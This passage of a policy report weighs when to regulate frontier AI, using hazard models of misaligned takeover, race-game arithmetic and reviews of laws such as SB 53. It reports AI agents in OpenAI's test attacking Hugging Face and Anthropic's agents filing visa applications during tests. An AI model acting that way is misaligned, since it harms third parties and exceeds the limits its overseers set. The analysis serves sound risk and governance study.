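Congress may be no faster. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three federal bills. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials limit how fast a company's models improve. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most other measures would start 18 months after the bill passed. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would start in July 2028, two years after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

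AI companies work on a much shorter timetable. News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026) describes Mythos 5, released in June, as an update to the Claude Mythos Preview that Anthropic had announced in April. If Anthropic updated its strongest model every two months, there would be nine updates between the SAFE AI Act's passage and the date most of the Act's measures take effect. A rule written for one model's faults could easily take effect too late for that model, though a rule about testing or reporting would still apply to its successors.

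One response is to slow AI development instead of speeding up lawmaking, though a binding pause would also need a law. Phil Aroneanu, who runs a new campaign to halt frontier AI development, told the Associated Press that a pause would give Congress enough time to write good legislation.

### Drafting before the evidence arrives

A bill introduced today also restrains nobody until it takes effect. Suppose the regulator's study takes 12 months and a rule takes 18 months from first draft to taking effect. If the legislature starts drafting now and the study finds no problem, it can cancel the rule six months before it would take effect. If it waits for the study to find a problem before drafting, the rule will take effect 30 months from now.

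The table shows the value of starting now if the rule costs 8 once it is in force and nothing before then. As before, *q* is 1 − exp(−*hT*), where *h* is the monthly hazard, but *T* is now the number of months until the rule takes effect.

| Monthly hazard | *q* if drafting starts now | *q* if drafting starts after the study | Average loss avoided by starting now | Chance of failed cancellation at which the gain disappears |
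|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 9% | 14% | 0.9 | 48% |
| 1% | 16% | 26% | 1.5 | 72% |
| 3% | 42% | 59% | 2.8 | 91% |

Starting early is better in every row unless the legislature is too likely to leave an unnecessary rule in place. The chance of that would have to be nearly half in the first row and more than half in the others. The EU's postponement suggests that legislatures can cancel or delay duties that have not begun. It also shows a weakness in the calculation, because a rule can cost companies money before it starts. Those that had prepared for the August deadline had already spent money on compliance when the EU moved it.

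Even if drafting begins today, the first 18 months of risk remain. At a hazard of 3 per cent a month, there is a 42 per cent chance that the rule comes too late. Only powers that a government already has, or can use as soon as a law passes, would help in that period.

### Ball's argument that there would be time

The policy analyst Dean Ball made one of the clearest cases for waiting during the debate over SB 1047 in 2024. In Hyperdimensional's *The Timing of AI Regulation*, he argued that clearer evidence of danger would lead to a better bill, probably from the federal government, which he thought better suited to the job than California. To think that waiting would leave no time to act, he wrote, a person had to believe three things:

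1. Models would jump from being unable to do much harm to being able to cause a catastrophe, which SB 1047 put at $500 million in damage or similar.
2. Those models would be uncontrolled.
3. Policymakers would remain indifferent while this happened, probably over 6 to 18 months.

Ball found the sudden jump the most believable of the three, because the damage from a cyberattack depends on the target as well as on the attacker's skill. Two closed models made a large jump in hacking ability in April 2026. But smaller incidents have come first, as someone who favours waiting would hope, and the harm has so far stayed well short of a catastrophe. Baker Botts found no damage above $1 billion and no widespread deaths in the incidents that leading laboratories had recently disclosed.

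Ball divided the belief about control into four possibilities, any one of which would be enough. The first was that the most capable models would be open from the start. He doubted this, although Meta's Mark Zuckerberg expected his company's open models to lead by the end of 2025. Ball was right, since the leading models are still closed.

Another possibility was that companies would control their closed models badly. Ball thought this unlikely because developers can monitor their customers and cut off anyone who misuses a model. This part of his argument has held up worst, because monitoring customers does little about a system that misbehaves before it has any customers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in OpenAI's own test, and its staff let the test continue after an alert. Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department during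 tests between May and August, according to a New York Times report cited in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

Ball also considered whether open developers would follow the leaders and publish models with catastrophic abilities. He thought only fanatics would, and that companies like Meta and Mistral had too much to lose. He did not discuss Chinese developers such as Z.ai, which published GLM-5.3's weights after its two-week delay. Nobody has shown that GLM-5.3 can cause a catastrophe, so Ball's prediction has not been proved wrong. But a company with ordinary commercial motives released a model whose abilities worried it, which makes his reason for confidence look weak.

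The fourth possibility was that a malicious group would build such a model itself. There is no public evidence that this has happened. Ball added, reasonably, that a state law could do little about it.

His claim that governments would not stay indifferent has held up best. He pointed to the pandemic as proof that the federal government could "turn on a dime" and said it already had strong powers over AI companies. In June 2026, a Commerce Department licensing order took Fable 5 offline three days after its release. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that later that month OpenAI agreed to a government request to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. Crowell & Moring note that the president also ordered a voluntary system for examining frontier models before release.

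Those measures came before the July attack became public, and they concerned people misusing a model. After the attack, which was much stronger evidence of misalignment, the administration's main responses were the voluntary White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force. The task force's leader, Jay Clayton, said in October that it was considering mandatory incident reporting. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that its charter includes the question of whether laboratories should have to tell the government about security breaches. The task force's report is due around 1 February 2027, more than six months after the attack. The European Commission already had enforcement powers. By early December it had sent requests for information but had not opened formal proceedings.

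Ball expected evidence to produce better bills, and it may have done so. Hashim and colleagues say politicians' vague statements have become concrete text over the past few months. The SAFE AI Act, for instance, would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, which is close to what happened at Hugging Face. Ball also expected evidence to drive the federal government to act, but no federal bill has passed. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain. The binding American rules on frontier safety come from states, including two that passed their laws before the attack.

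Ball's list also has a logical problem, because a person can worry about waiting without believing all three claims, as long as they think the combination is likely enough. Suppose someone puts the chance of a sudden jump at 70 per cent, the chance that the models are then uncontrolled at 60 per cent, and the chance that governments then respond too slowly at 40 per cent. The chance of all three is 17 per cent. That person can agree with Ball that the combination is unlikely, but if they use 17 per cent as their lock-in probability, it is still above the 12.5 per cent at which the example's regulator should stop waiting. Ball needed to show that the combination was very unlikely, and his third claim should have been about speed instead of indifference, since a government that cares a great deal can still take two years to respond.

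Ball supported SB 53 in 2025. Rob Wiblin attributes Ball's change of position to the new abilities of "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first of them in September 2024, about two weeks before the veto of SB 1047. In an interview with Wiblin recorded in September 2025, five days before Newsom signed SB 53, Ball still warned that "regulation invites path dependency" and that ambitious rules could lock society into a bad arrangement. He thought governments could take small steps in the meantime.

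This is roughly how waiting for evidence should work. Ball named in advance the kind of evidence that would matter to him and changed his position when he saw it. SB 53 was also much less burdensome than SB 1047, which lowered the threshold for acting, so he might have supported it with less new evidence. His distinction between small steps and ambitious ones is harder to apply when the ambitious ones take 18 months or more to come into force, because a government that wants them ready in time has to start while the evidence is still incomplete.

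## What safety research and rivals do with a delay

The pause that Aroneanu proposes would give Congress time to legislate and researchers time to make AI systems safer. In the invented example so far, a delay could reveal whether future systems were dangerous but could not make them safer. Slowing development can, because researchers may learn to prevent a fault before a company builds a system that has it. The benefit depends on how productive safety research is and on what competitors do during the delay.

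### Revealing the danger and reducing it

Suppose the provisional rule holds back development while the study runs. The rule still costs 2 during the delay and another 8 if the regulator keeps it afterwards. If the systems would have been dangerous, safety research during the delay makes them safe with probability *f*. Nobody can tell whether the research has succeeded, and the study is as reliable as before about the original danger.

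| Chance *f* that research removes the danger | Average loss without the study | Average loss with the study | Value of the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8.56 | 1.44 |
| 25% | 10 | 7.56 | 2.44 |
| 50% | 10 | 6.56 | 3.44 |
| 60% | 10 | 6.16 | 3.84 |
| 75% | 7 | 5.56 | 1.44 |
| 90% | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Research that succeeds half the time cuts the chance of danger from 20 to 10 per cent. Without a study, this saves the regulator nothing, because they still keep the rule, which is worthwhile whenever that chance is above 8 per cent. With the study, the same research saves 2, because dropping the rule after a quiet result is less likely to be a mistake. If *f*, the chance that research succeeds, is above 60 per cent, the regulator would drop the rule even without a study, and above 84 per cent they would drop it even after an alarm. Someone who expects research to solve the problem therefore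 has a strong reason to slow development, almost regardless of what the delay reveals.

Competitors outside the regulator's reach weaken the case for a provisional rule. Suppose research achieves nothing and the lock-in probability *q* is 30 per cent with no rule. If foreign companies keep *q* at 20 per cent even when domestic ones stop, the provisional rule loses 11.76 on average and waiting loses 11.36. The rule is better than waiting only if it lowers *q* by more than 12.5 percentage points.

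### State hazard and step hazard

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models what a company does with a delay. The model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The company divides a growing stock of computing power among serving customers, capability research (training stronger models) and safety research. The catastrophe in the model is an irreversible loss of human control, which Gan attributes to misalignment.

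He separates two sources of danger, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom. State hazard comes from having a system of a given ability in the world, and it builds up with every month of use. Step hazard comes from training a stronger system whose properties nobody yet knows, and it builds up with progress, however fast or slow. The total hazard per month is

[*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × *F*′] × e^(−*S*).

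*F* is the level of capability, and *F*′ is the speed at which it rises. *h* is the state hazard at that level, and *k* is the step hazard for each unit of progress. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, and the hazard halves each time *S* rises by about 0.69.

A company that goes half as fast spends twice as long at each level, which doubles its exposure to state hazard but leaves step hazard unchanged. So if safety research achieves nothing, slowing down makes a catastrophe more likely. In Gan's main scenario, stretching the takeoff period from 18 to 30 months by limiting capability research would then add 5.4 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe.

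A complete one-year pause at the start would lower the risk by 4.7 points even if safety research achieved nothing, because computing power keeps growing during the pause and the company then passes more quickly through the levels where state hazard is high. This assumes that moving faster doesn't make each step more dangerous. If it does, catching up after a pause could add risk.

### A ceiling on risk and a deadline for progress

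Proposals to slow AI development are usually meant to limit both danger and delay. The AI Futures Project, which produced the *AI 2027* scenario, suggests capping each leading company's existential risk at, for example, 1 per cent a month. It also estimates that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leading developers halted. Gan turns these figures into a ceiling on monthly risk and a rule that no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late.

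Whether a government can keep both promises depends on some simple arithmetic:

1. With no safety knowledge, the final system would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, enough to make a catastrophe 94 per cent likely if it lasted a full month. The ceiling is 0.0492 for three companies together. Safety research therefore has to cut the hazard by a factor of about 57.
2. That takes 5.8 halvings.
3. If all computing power went to safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, so the work would take about 17 months.
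4. Development takes 18 months at full speed and may take 12 more, which gives a limit of 30 months.

At the productivity Gan assumes, the research would take 17 months, which is within the 30-month limit. If it were half as productive, it would take 34. The two promises cannot both be kept if productivity is below 57 per cent of what Gan assumes. The regulator has to set both limits before anyone knows how productive the research will be. To guarantee both, it must be able to rule out productivity below some minimum, and more evidence that AI is dangerous would not help it do that.

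Even 57 per cent would not be enough, because a company cannot put all its computing power into safety research and also develop the final system. Under Gan's "learn-then-replay" policy, the company puts all its computing power into safety research for the first 12 months. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so it can follow its original development path with an eighth of the total instead of half, and use the rest for more safety research. The company can then keep both promises if productivity is at least 69 per cent of the assumed value. Between 57 and 69 per cent, Gan's results do not show whether any schedule would work.

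At the 69 per cent minimum, the policy leaves an 8 per cent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 per cent at full speed in the main scenario. Customers lose 13 per cent of the value they would have received over five years. That loss looks small only because AI services become much more valuable in the later years. Customers get nothing for the first 30 months, and few companies could survive that long without customers unless somebody else paid.

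If evidence let the regulator rule out research productivity below the assumed value, the company could study for 7.5 months instead of 12 and keep serving some customers during development. This would reduce the five-year cost of the guarantee from 13 to 4.1 per cent. The risk would still be about 8 per cent if productivity were exactly at the assumed value.

The ceiling alone would allow a much higher risk than these results suggest. If the hazard stayed just under 0.0492 for all 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 77 per cent. The simulated risk is lower because the hazard is far below the ceiling most of the time.

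### Where the numbers come from

Gan bases his figures on the AI Futures Project's judgments, and he says they are not estimates. The project supplied the 18 months, the 75 per cent risk and the one year that a rival would need. It also judged that having outside assessors limit each company's risk would cut the danger from 75 to about 40 per cent.

Gan derives the productivity of research from that last judgment. He treats the regime as a 12-month pause and calculates how fast research would have to reduce the hazard to bring the risk down to 40 per cent. He gets 8.3 per cent a month when safety research receives its usual 5 per cent of computing power. This rate matters more than any other number in the model, but Gan derived it from a forecast and nobody has measured it.

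Gan cites a group of forecasters who put the full-speed risk much lower, giving 25 per cent for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. In his model a lower risk leaves the minimum productivity unchanged only because he lowers the ceiling in proportion. If the ceiling stayed at 0.0492 and research were as productive as before, a full-speed risk of 25 per cent would require about ten and a half months of work instead of 17.

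Some of the benefit does not require slowing capability research. A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026), models taking the extra computing power for safety from customers, so that every new capability still arrives on its original date. If customers give up services worth about two months of the takeoff period, the risk falls from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if the initial risk is lower. Also cutting capability research would then lower the risk by less than one further percentage point. A delay reduces risk much more than this only if it is long or if safety research gets much more of the computing power.

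### When to pause

A month's pause lowers the risk if that month's research removes more hazard from later development than the system already in use creates during the pause. At the start of Gan's scenario, the research removes a hazard of 0.119 and the existing system creates one of 0.002, so pausing is clearly worthwhile. After about month 16 of 18, pausing raises the risk, because the existing system is dangerous and little development remains for the research to make safer. A government that waits for unmistakable danger before ordering a pause could therefore raise the risk, unless it also takes the existing system out of use.

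A later pause could be worth more, though, because researchers may learn more from stronger systems, and what they learn from weak ones may not carry over. According to Gan, Bostrom's 2026 working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* covers several phases and allows for this possibility. Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire, including unused computing power that could make development very fast once the pause ends.

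Gan tests the argument for starting later by considering a one-year pause in which safety research gets the computing power that capability research was using. If research becomes three times as productive by the end of the takeoff period, pausing at the start is still best. If half of early knowledge also becomes useless by then, the best time to start is month 9. The final risk is then 27 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for an immediate pause, so starting at the wrong time adds little risk in this case.

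### Why a shared catastrophe may not slow a race

Gan treats the rival's deployment as a fixed deadline. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, asks how rivals decide when to deploy. In ordinary real-options theory, a firm that waits avoids the loss if the investment turns out badly, but waiting doesn't protect it if a rival's misaligned system destroys everyone.

Tan's basic case has two countries, and the first to deploy an aligned system takes the whole prize. Let *V* be the value of the prize, π the probability that the system is aligned, *D* the harm each country suffers in a catastrophe and *I* the cost of deploying. A country that deploys first expects

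π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*,

and a country that lets the other deploy first expects −(1 − π)*D*. The expected catastrophe appears in both expressions, so it drops out of the comparison. Going first is better whenever π*V* is greater than *I*, however large *D* may be.

For example, suppose the chance of alignment is 80 per cent, the harm to each country from misalignment is 100 and the cost of deploying is 8. Each country then prefers going first to letting the other do so if the prize is worth more than 10, but the leader expects to gain from deployment only if the prize is worth more than 35. Because the follower suffers too, the two countries together expect to gain only if it is worth more than 60. If the prize is worth 20, the leader expects to lose 12 and the follower 20, so both want to lead, although each would lose nothing if neither deployed. Tan calls the range from 10 to 35 the "suicide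 region". If the harm is 1,000, the range runs from 10 to 260.

This depends on each country being certain that the other will deploy. If one country might hold back when the other does, the size of the catastrophe matters again, and a larger one favours waiting. With a prize of 20 and a harm of 100, waiting is better for a country if the chance that its rival will also wait is above 40 per cent. With a harm of 1,000, the chance only has to be above 4 per cent.

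Tan cites a 2025 study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which similarly found that both sides can stably choose safety if the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of going first. He replies that they model the choice before a race begins, whereas the countries in his model are already racing and expect each other to accelerate. Which model fits may depend on whether each side can see what the other is doing. Tan thinks reliable monitoring would calm the early part of a race but could set off a sprint near the end, when the country that is behind sees that it is about to lose.

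Tan also compares leading and following at a single moment. In his model, alignment becomes more likely the longer research continues, so a rival that deployed six months later would deploy a safer system. A country that gave up the lead could gain from that delay. Tan leaves it to future research to estimate the value of the option to wait, so he has not shown that this value is zero.

The assumption that the two countries' systems are equally safe also matters. If one country believes its own system is 10 percentage points more likely to be aligned than its rival's, preventing the rival's deployment is worth another 10 to it when the harm is 100. That exceeds the 8 it loses by deploying, so it would go first even if the prize were worthless. The same formula implies that a country that thinks its rival's system is safer than its own has a reason to hold back.

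The winner-takes-all assumption is the hardest to judge. Tan means it to apply to AI that would give one country decisive dominance. It doesn't describe today's market, where open models follow the leading closed ones within months. In the example, neither country would deploy too early if the follower could count on about 42 per cent of the prize. Tan proposes agreements to share the gains, and would also require deposits that developers forfeit if they deploy without a safety certificate. Deposits alone would have to be twice the cost of the catastrophe to remove the incentive to deploy too early, which he admits nobody could pay.

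### The argument over "an extra year or two"

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026). His reasons are that AI systems are increasingly helping to build their successors, and that the agents that attacked Hugging Face might have done catastrophic damage if they had been more capable. He fears that a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He argues that slowing down could greatly reduce the risk if it gained "even an extra year or two" for alignment work.

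Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them. This argument for a later pause requires research to become much more productive as models improve. A threefold rise in productivity was not enough in Gan's scenario, although Amodei is comparing much earlier models.

Gan's formula for a pause at the start of the takeoff period gives a rough idea of what the extra time would be worth. In the table, the risk without a pause stays at 75 per cent and safety research gets its usual share of computing power.

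| Length of pause | Risk if research is as productive as Gan assumes | Risk if it is half as productive | Risk if it achieves nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 72% | 74% | 75% |
| 5 months | 60% | 68% | 75% |
| 12 months | 40% | 57% | 76% |
| 24 months | 18% | 41% | 76% |

On these assumptions, a two-year pause with productive research could fairly be said to "greatly reduce" the risk, but a one-year pause with research half as productive could not. Moving more computing power into safety work would improve the figures in the first two columns. Even so, lengthening the pause eventually stops helping. With the productivity Gan assumes, the risk never falls below about 2.7 per cent, however long the pause, because the system already in use remains a danger while everyone waits.

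Amodei proposed that companies give independent evaluators access like that of employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments seek agreement with authoritarian countries. He does not want a halt to training or a slowdown that would let China overtake, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

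Other developers mostly agreed in public. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reports that Sam Altman promised evaluators the same access at OpenAI, that Elon Musk backed the call, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the direction but said the details needed work. OpenAI had already paused training of its most capable model for a little over two weeks. Tan's model predicts that a limited disaster will not slow a race. These reactions are some evidence against it, although a two-week pause and a statement of support require little sacrifice.

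The governments' replies fit his model better. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump refused the proposal, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". China's leader reportedly called it a "Cold War playbook", and the state-run Global Times described it as an attempt to hold back China's AI. The two governments have since agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which falls well short of a limit on development.

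*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines possible legislation that includes a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a company could use a significantly stronger model to improve its successors. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version and has delayed one large training run by six weeks.

These measures would gain much less than a year. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's median projections, which Lifland describes as highly uncertain.

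| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days, throughout the takeoff period | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The six-week delay to one training run would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Under Gan's formula, a five-month delay, the largest in the table, would cut the risk from 75 to about 60 per cent if it all came at the start. It would probably reduce the risk by less if it were spread over the whole takeoff period.

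Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland replies that making them that small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, which the AI Futures Project puts at four to eight months. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. The two disagree about how productive a year of safety research would be and whether China might agree to slow down.

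Embedded evaluators could help with the second problem, at least among American companies, by showing each developer whether the others are slowing down. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with them. But the blogger thezvi reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

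## Rules that gather evidence and can be withdrawn

Evaluators who work inside AI companies see only what the companies agree to show them, but a law could guarantee them access without slowing anyone's research. Governments have several other options between doing nothing and imposing a permanent restriction. To choose among them, a regulator needs to know what evidence each one produces, what harm it prevents in the meantime, and how hard it would be to withdraw if the evidence is reassuring.

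| Instrument | Evidence it produces | What it prevents during the delay | Cost of withdrawing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting and incident disclosure | What developers know about their own systems | Very little directly | Low, and the government keeps what it has learned |
| Audits and outside evaluators | A check on developers' reports, and sometimes new tests | Little, unless release has to wait for the result | Low to moderate, because companies and auditors have hired staff |
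| Whistleblower protection | What developers know but have not reported | Very little directly | Very low |
| Limits with an expiry date | Little, and they may cut off evidence from use | Most of the harm, if they work | Low if they lapse on time, apart from money already spent on compliance |
| Commitments triggered by stated findings | None of their own | Nothing until the trigger | None if nothing triggers them |

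### Process and substantive regulation

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their AI systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a duty to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, reason to postpone substantive regulation. But they argue that missing evidence is a reason to pass process regulation, because it will help produce that evidence.

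The case for rules that gather evidence depends on who controls that evidence. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the chatbot but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down dangers they notice, because an opposing lawyer may find the document. AI companies also fund or carry out much of the research. Even when nobody hides anything, a long run of good results can mislead people, as nine successful launches did before the *Challenger* space shuttle exploded in 1986. A government that simply waits may therefore receive little evidence, and that evidence will probably be too reassuring.

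Casper and colleagues propose 15 measures. Among other things, developers would register their most advanced systems, report their own risk assessments, commission outside ones, and document their computing power, security and shutdown procedures. Courts could compare a developer's documents with those of its competitors. Documenting precautions could prevent some harm as well as produce evidence, since a company that has to record its precautions has a reason to take better ones. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 measures and the United States had adopted one, a government institute for AI safety.

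The invented example supports their claim if process rules greatly improve the evidence. The original study, which caught 80 per cent of dangerous cases and gave false alarms in 20 per cent of safe ones, could change someone's decision only if their initial estimate was between 2.7 and 31 per cent. Suppose reporting and audits raise the detection rate to 95 per cent and cut the false alarm rate to 10 per cent. The study could then change the decision of anyone who started between about 1.2 and 67 per cent. The worried person at 40 per cent, who would have ignored the original study, would now drop the rule if the study raised no alarm. An alarm would raise the sceptic's estimate from 1 per cent to 8.8 per cent, just short of changing their decision. Nobody has measured how much any reporting law improves the evidence, so these figures are only a best case.

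A process rule can also act as a substantive one in practice. If a company may not release a system until an audit is finished, and the audit takes three months, the rule bans release for three months.

### What current laws bring in

Bommasani and colleagues recommended an approach they called "trust but verify". SB 53 adopted key elements of their report, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). *Trust but Verify* (2026), a later report from the Carnegie Endowment, describes SB 53 as an attempt to ease the evidence dilemma by generating evidence for future policy.

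According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the law applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who trains a model above its computing threshold, and more strictly to "large" ones, whose yearly revenue exceeds $500 million. In January 2026, OpenAI was the only company publicly known to meet both thresholds. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, send the state a quarterly summary of their risk assessments, and avoid materially false statements about those risks. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

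The duties are binding but leave their content largely to the companies. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the bill sets no particular standards and simply requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. A company with weak safeguards could presumably comply by describing them accurately, though the public would at least know about them.

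Incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from public-records requests. Under the text the California Legislature passed, the office "may" forward them to legislators, the governor or the federal government, so the lawmakers who would write the next law have no right to see them. From 2027 the office must publish anonymised yearly summaries, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. The office also lacks clear powers to make a company change its behaviour, as LawAI points out, and the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene unless someone has broken the law.

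Whistleblowers can fill some of the gaps, because they may know what a company has left out of its reports. SB 53 protects any employee who reports a violation of the law. But a dangerous system may not violate any law, and only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical incidents can safely report such a danger. That group could include a large share of the staff or only a few members of the safety team. Contractors and outside evaluators have no protection, though companies often use them to test for danger. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who was eligible for protection. The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53, although a whistleblower can also sue for damages.

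New York's RAISE Act, like SB 53, mostly makes companies publish the kinds of documents they were already producing voluntarily. Illinois also requires yearly outside audits, which should show whether those documents are true, but not until 2028. Some people who are wary of regulation also support this kind of law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can, and AEI also published Rinehart's case for waiting.

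The European Union asks for more detail. Under the code of practice that accompanies the AI Act, a developer prepares a safety framework and then a separate report on how each model complies with it. Developers do not always have to send these documents to the regulator, but the European Commission can evaluate a model itself and act on the result. American states mostly depend on a company to respond to its own report. The White House accord provides still less oversight, since the companies choose their auditor and no agency supervises them.

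Auditors who depend on the companies for work may not be fully independent. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) quotes Rif Saurous of METR, who told a state hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories so that the work continues. In November, an expert panel advising California's governor recommended that the state license auditors and consider assigning them to companies. It also recommended cutting the deadline for reporting critical incidents to 48 hours. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) adds that independent testing would cover training and development as well as release, so it could include systems that only a company's staff can use.

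According to the Russian technology site iXBT (*Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ*, 2026), Anthropic has proposed paying evaluators from a state-run fund. OpenAI would separate technical evaluations of a system's safety from yearly audits of whether the company follows its own rules. This distinction is useful to a regulator who wants to learn about misalignment, because a company could pass every compliance audit while its models became more dangerous.

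### Radical Optionality

Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock build a whole strategy around evidence and preparation in *Radical Optionality*, published in April 2026. A preview of the essay listed five assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that someone will develop transformative AI, which would change society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, within about ten years.
2. Its benefits will probably outweigh its risks, especially with sensible governance.
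3. Nobody knows how or when it will arrive or how best to govern it.
4. Because it will have military as well as civilian uses, it will eventually need some government oversight.
5. Governments need so long to build competent institutions that they may run out of time if they wait for the uncertainty to clear.

The published essay drops the second assumption. The other four make a good case for building capacity early, but they do not show that restrictions should wait. In the invented example, a regulator who thinks the lock-in probability *q* is 30 per cent can accept all four and still want a provisional rule. Winter and Bullock argue against early restrictions on historical grounds, saying that new technologies have usually benefited society in the long run and that governments have been bad at predicting them. For instance, the personal computer made the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992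 mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed. Three months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Winter and Bullock also accepted that a substantive response could be necessary if transformative AI is imminent and "dire risks to public safety are manifesting".

The proposals would first require companies to publish what they can without revealing trade secrets and to report more sensitive findings to a federal agency. Audits would begin once these disclosure rules were working. A federal law would protect employees who reported a serious danger, even if the company had broken no law. Governments would share findings with allies, pay for more testing and hire more experts than they currently need. They might also keep a reserve corps from industry for emergencies.

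Winter and Bullock also want agencies to define which models a law covers, because agencies can update a definition faster than a legislature can. SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring a state department to review its definitions every year, but the department can only recommend changes to the legislature.

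Another proposal is to set security standards for model weights. Unlike the measures that gather information, these standards directly lower *q* by preventing thefts that could put a system beyond recall.

They would also have Congress leave state AI laws in place until it decides what should replace them. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium that would have barred most state AI laws for up to ten years. Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, so a federal replacement would have been unlikely and the moratorium would have been hard to reverse, possibly as hard to reverse as a regulation.

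Winter and Bullock say governments should be willing to spend "an almost unlimited amount of money" on this, since even a 5 per cent chance of helping would justify the cost. But the value of evidence is limited. In the example, replacing the improved study with a perfect one would save at most 1.56 for a regulator who waits, on a scale where the catastrophe does harm of 100. If the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, that is still $15.6 billion, so the limit may be well above what a government is likely to spend.

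### Capacity that goes unused or does harm

Winter and Bullock concede that most of this capacity would be redundant if AI progress stalled. The experts might also be hard to keep. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one contributor has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, but another has joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on the report, has joined OpenAI.

Misuse by the government is a more serious worry. Bullock considers the libertarian objection that a government given new powers will use them on problems it has imagined, and he admits that he can't rule this out. He and Winter answer that reporting duties and better hiring are hard to abuse, and that elected officials can supervise the agencies. A reader replied to Bullock that supervision by politicians may itself be the problem. The Supreme Court had just ruled that the president can fire members of the Federal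 Trade Commission, which has handled much American technology regulation, at will. That makes it harder to build an expert staff that outlasts an administration.

Casper and colleagues consider a related fear, that disclosure will lead to heavier regulation later. They reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers. This is a good reply if officials also relax their rules when the information is reassuring, but if they respond only to alarming information, companies have a reason to fear even harmless reporting duties.

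Winter and Bullock leave broader emergency powers out of their proposals because of the risk of abuse. They point to the US Department of War's dispute with Anthropic, in which the government appeared to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish a company over a contract negotiation. Americans for Responsible Innovation, by contrast, argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the government needs the legal authority to respond at once if transparency reveals that a catastrophe is imminent, and that SB 53 provides no such authority.

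### Better evidence without the power to act

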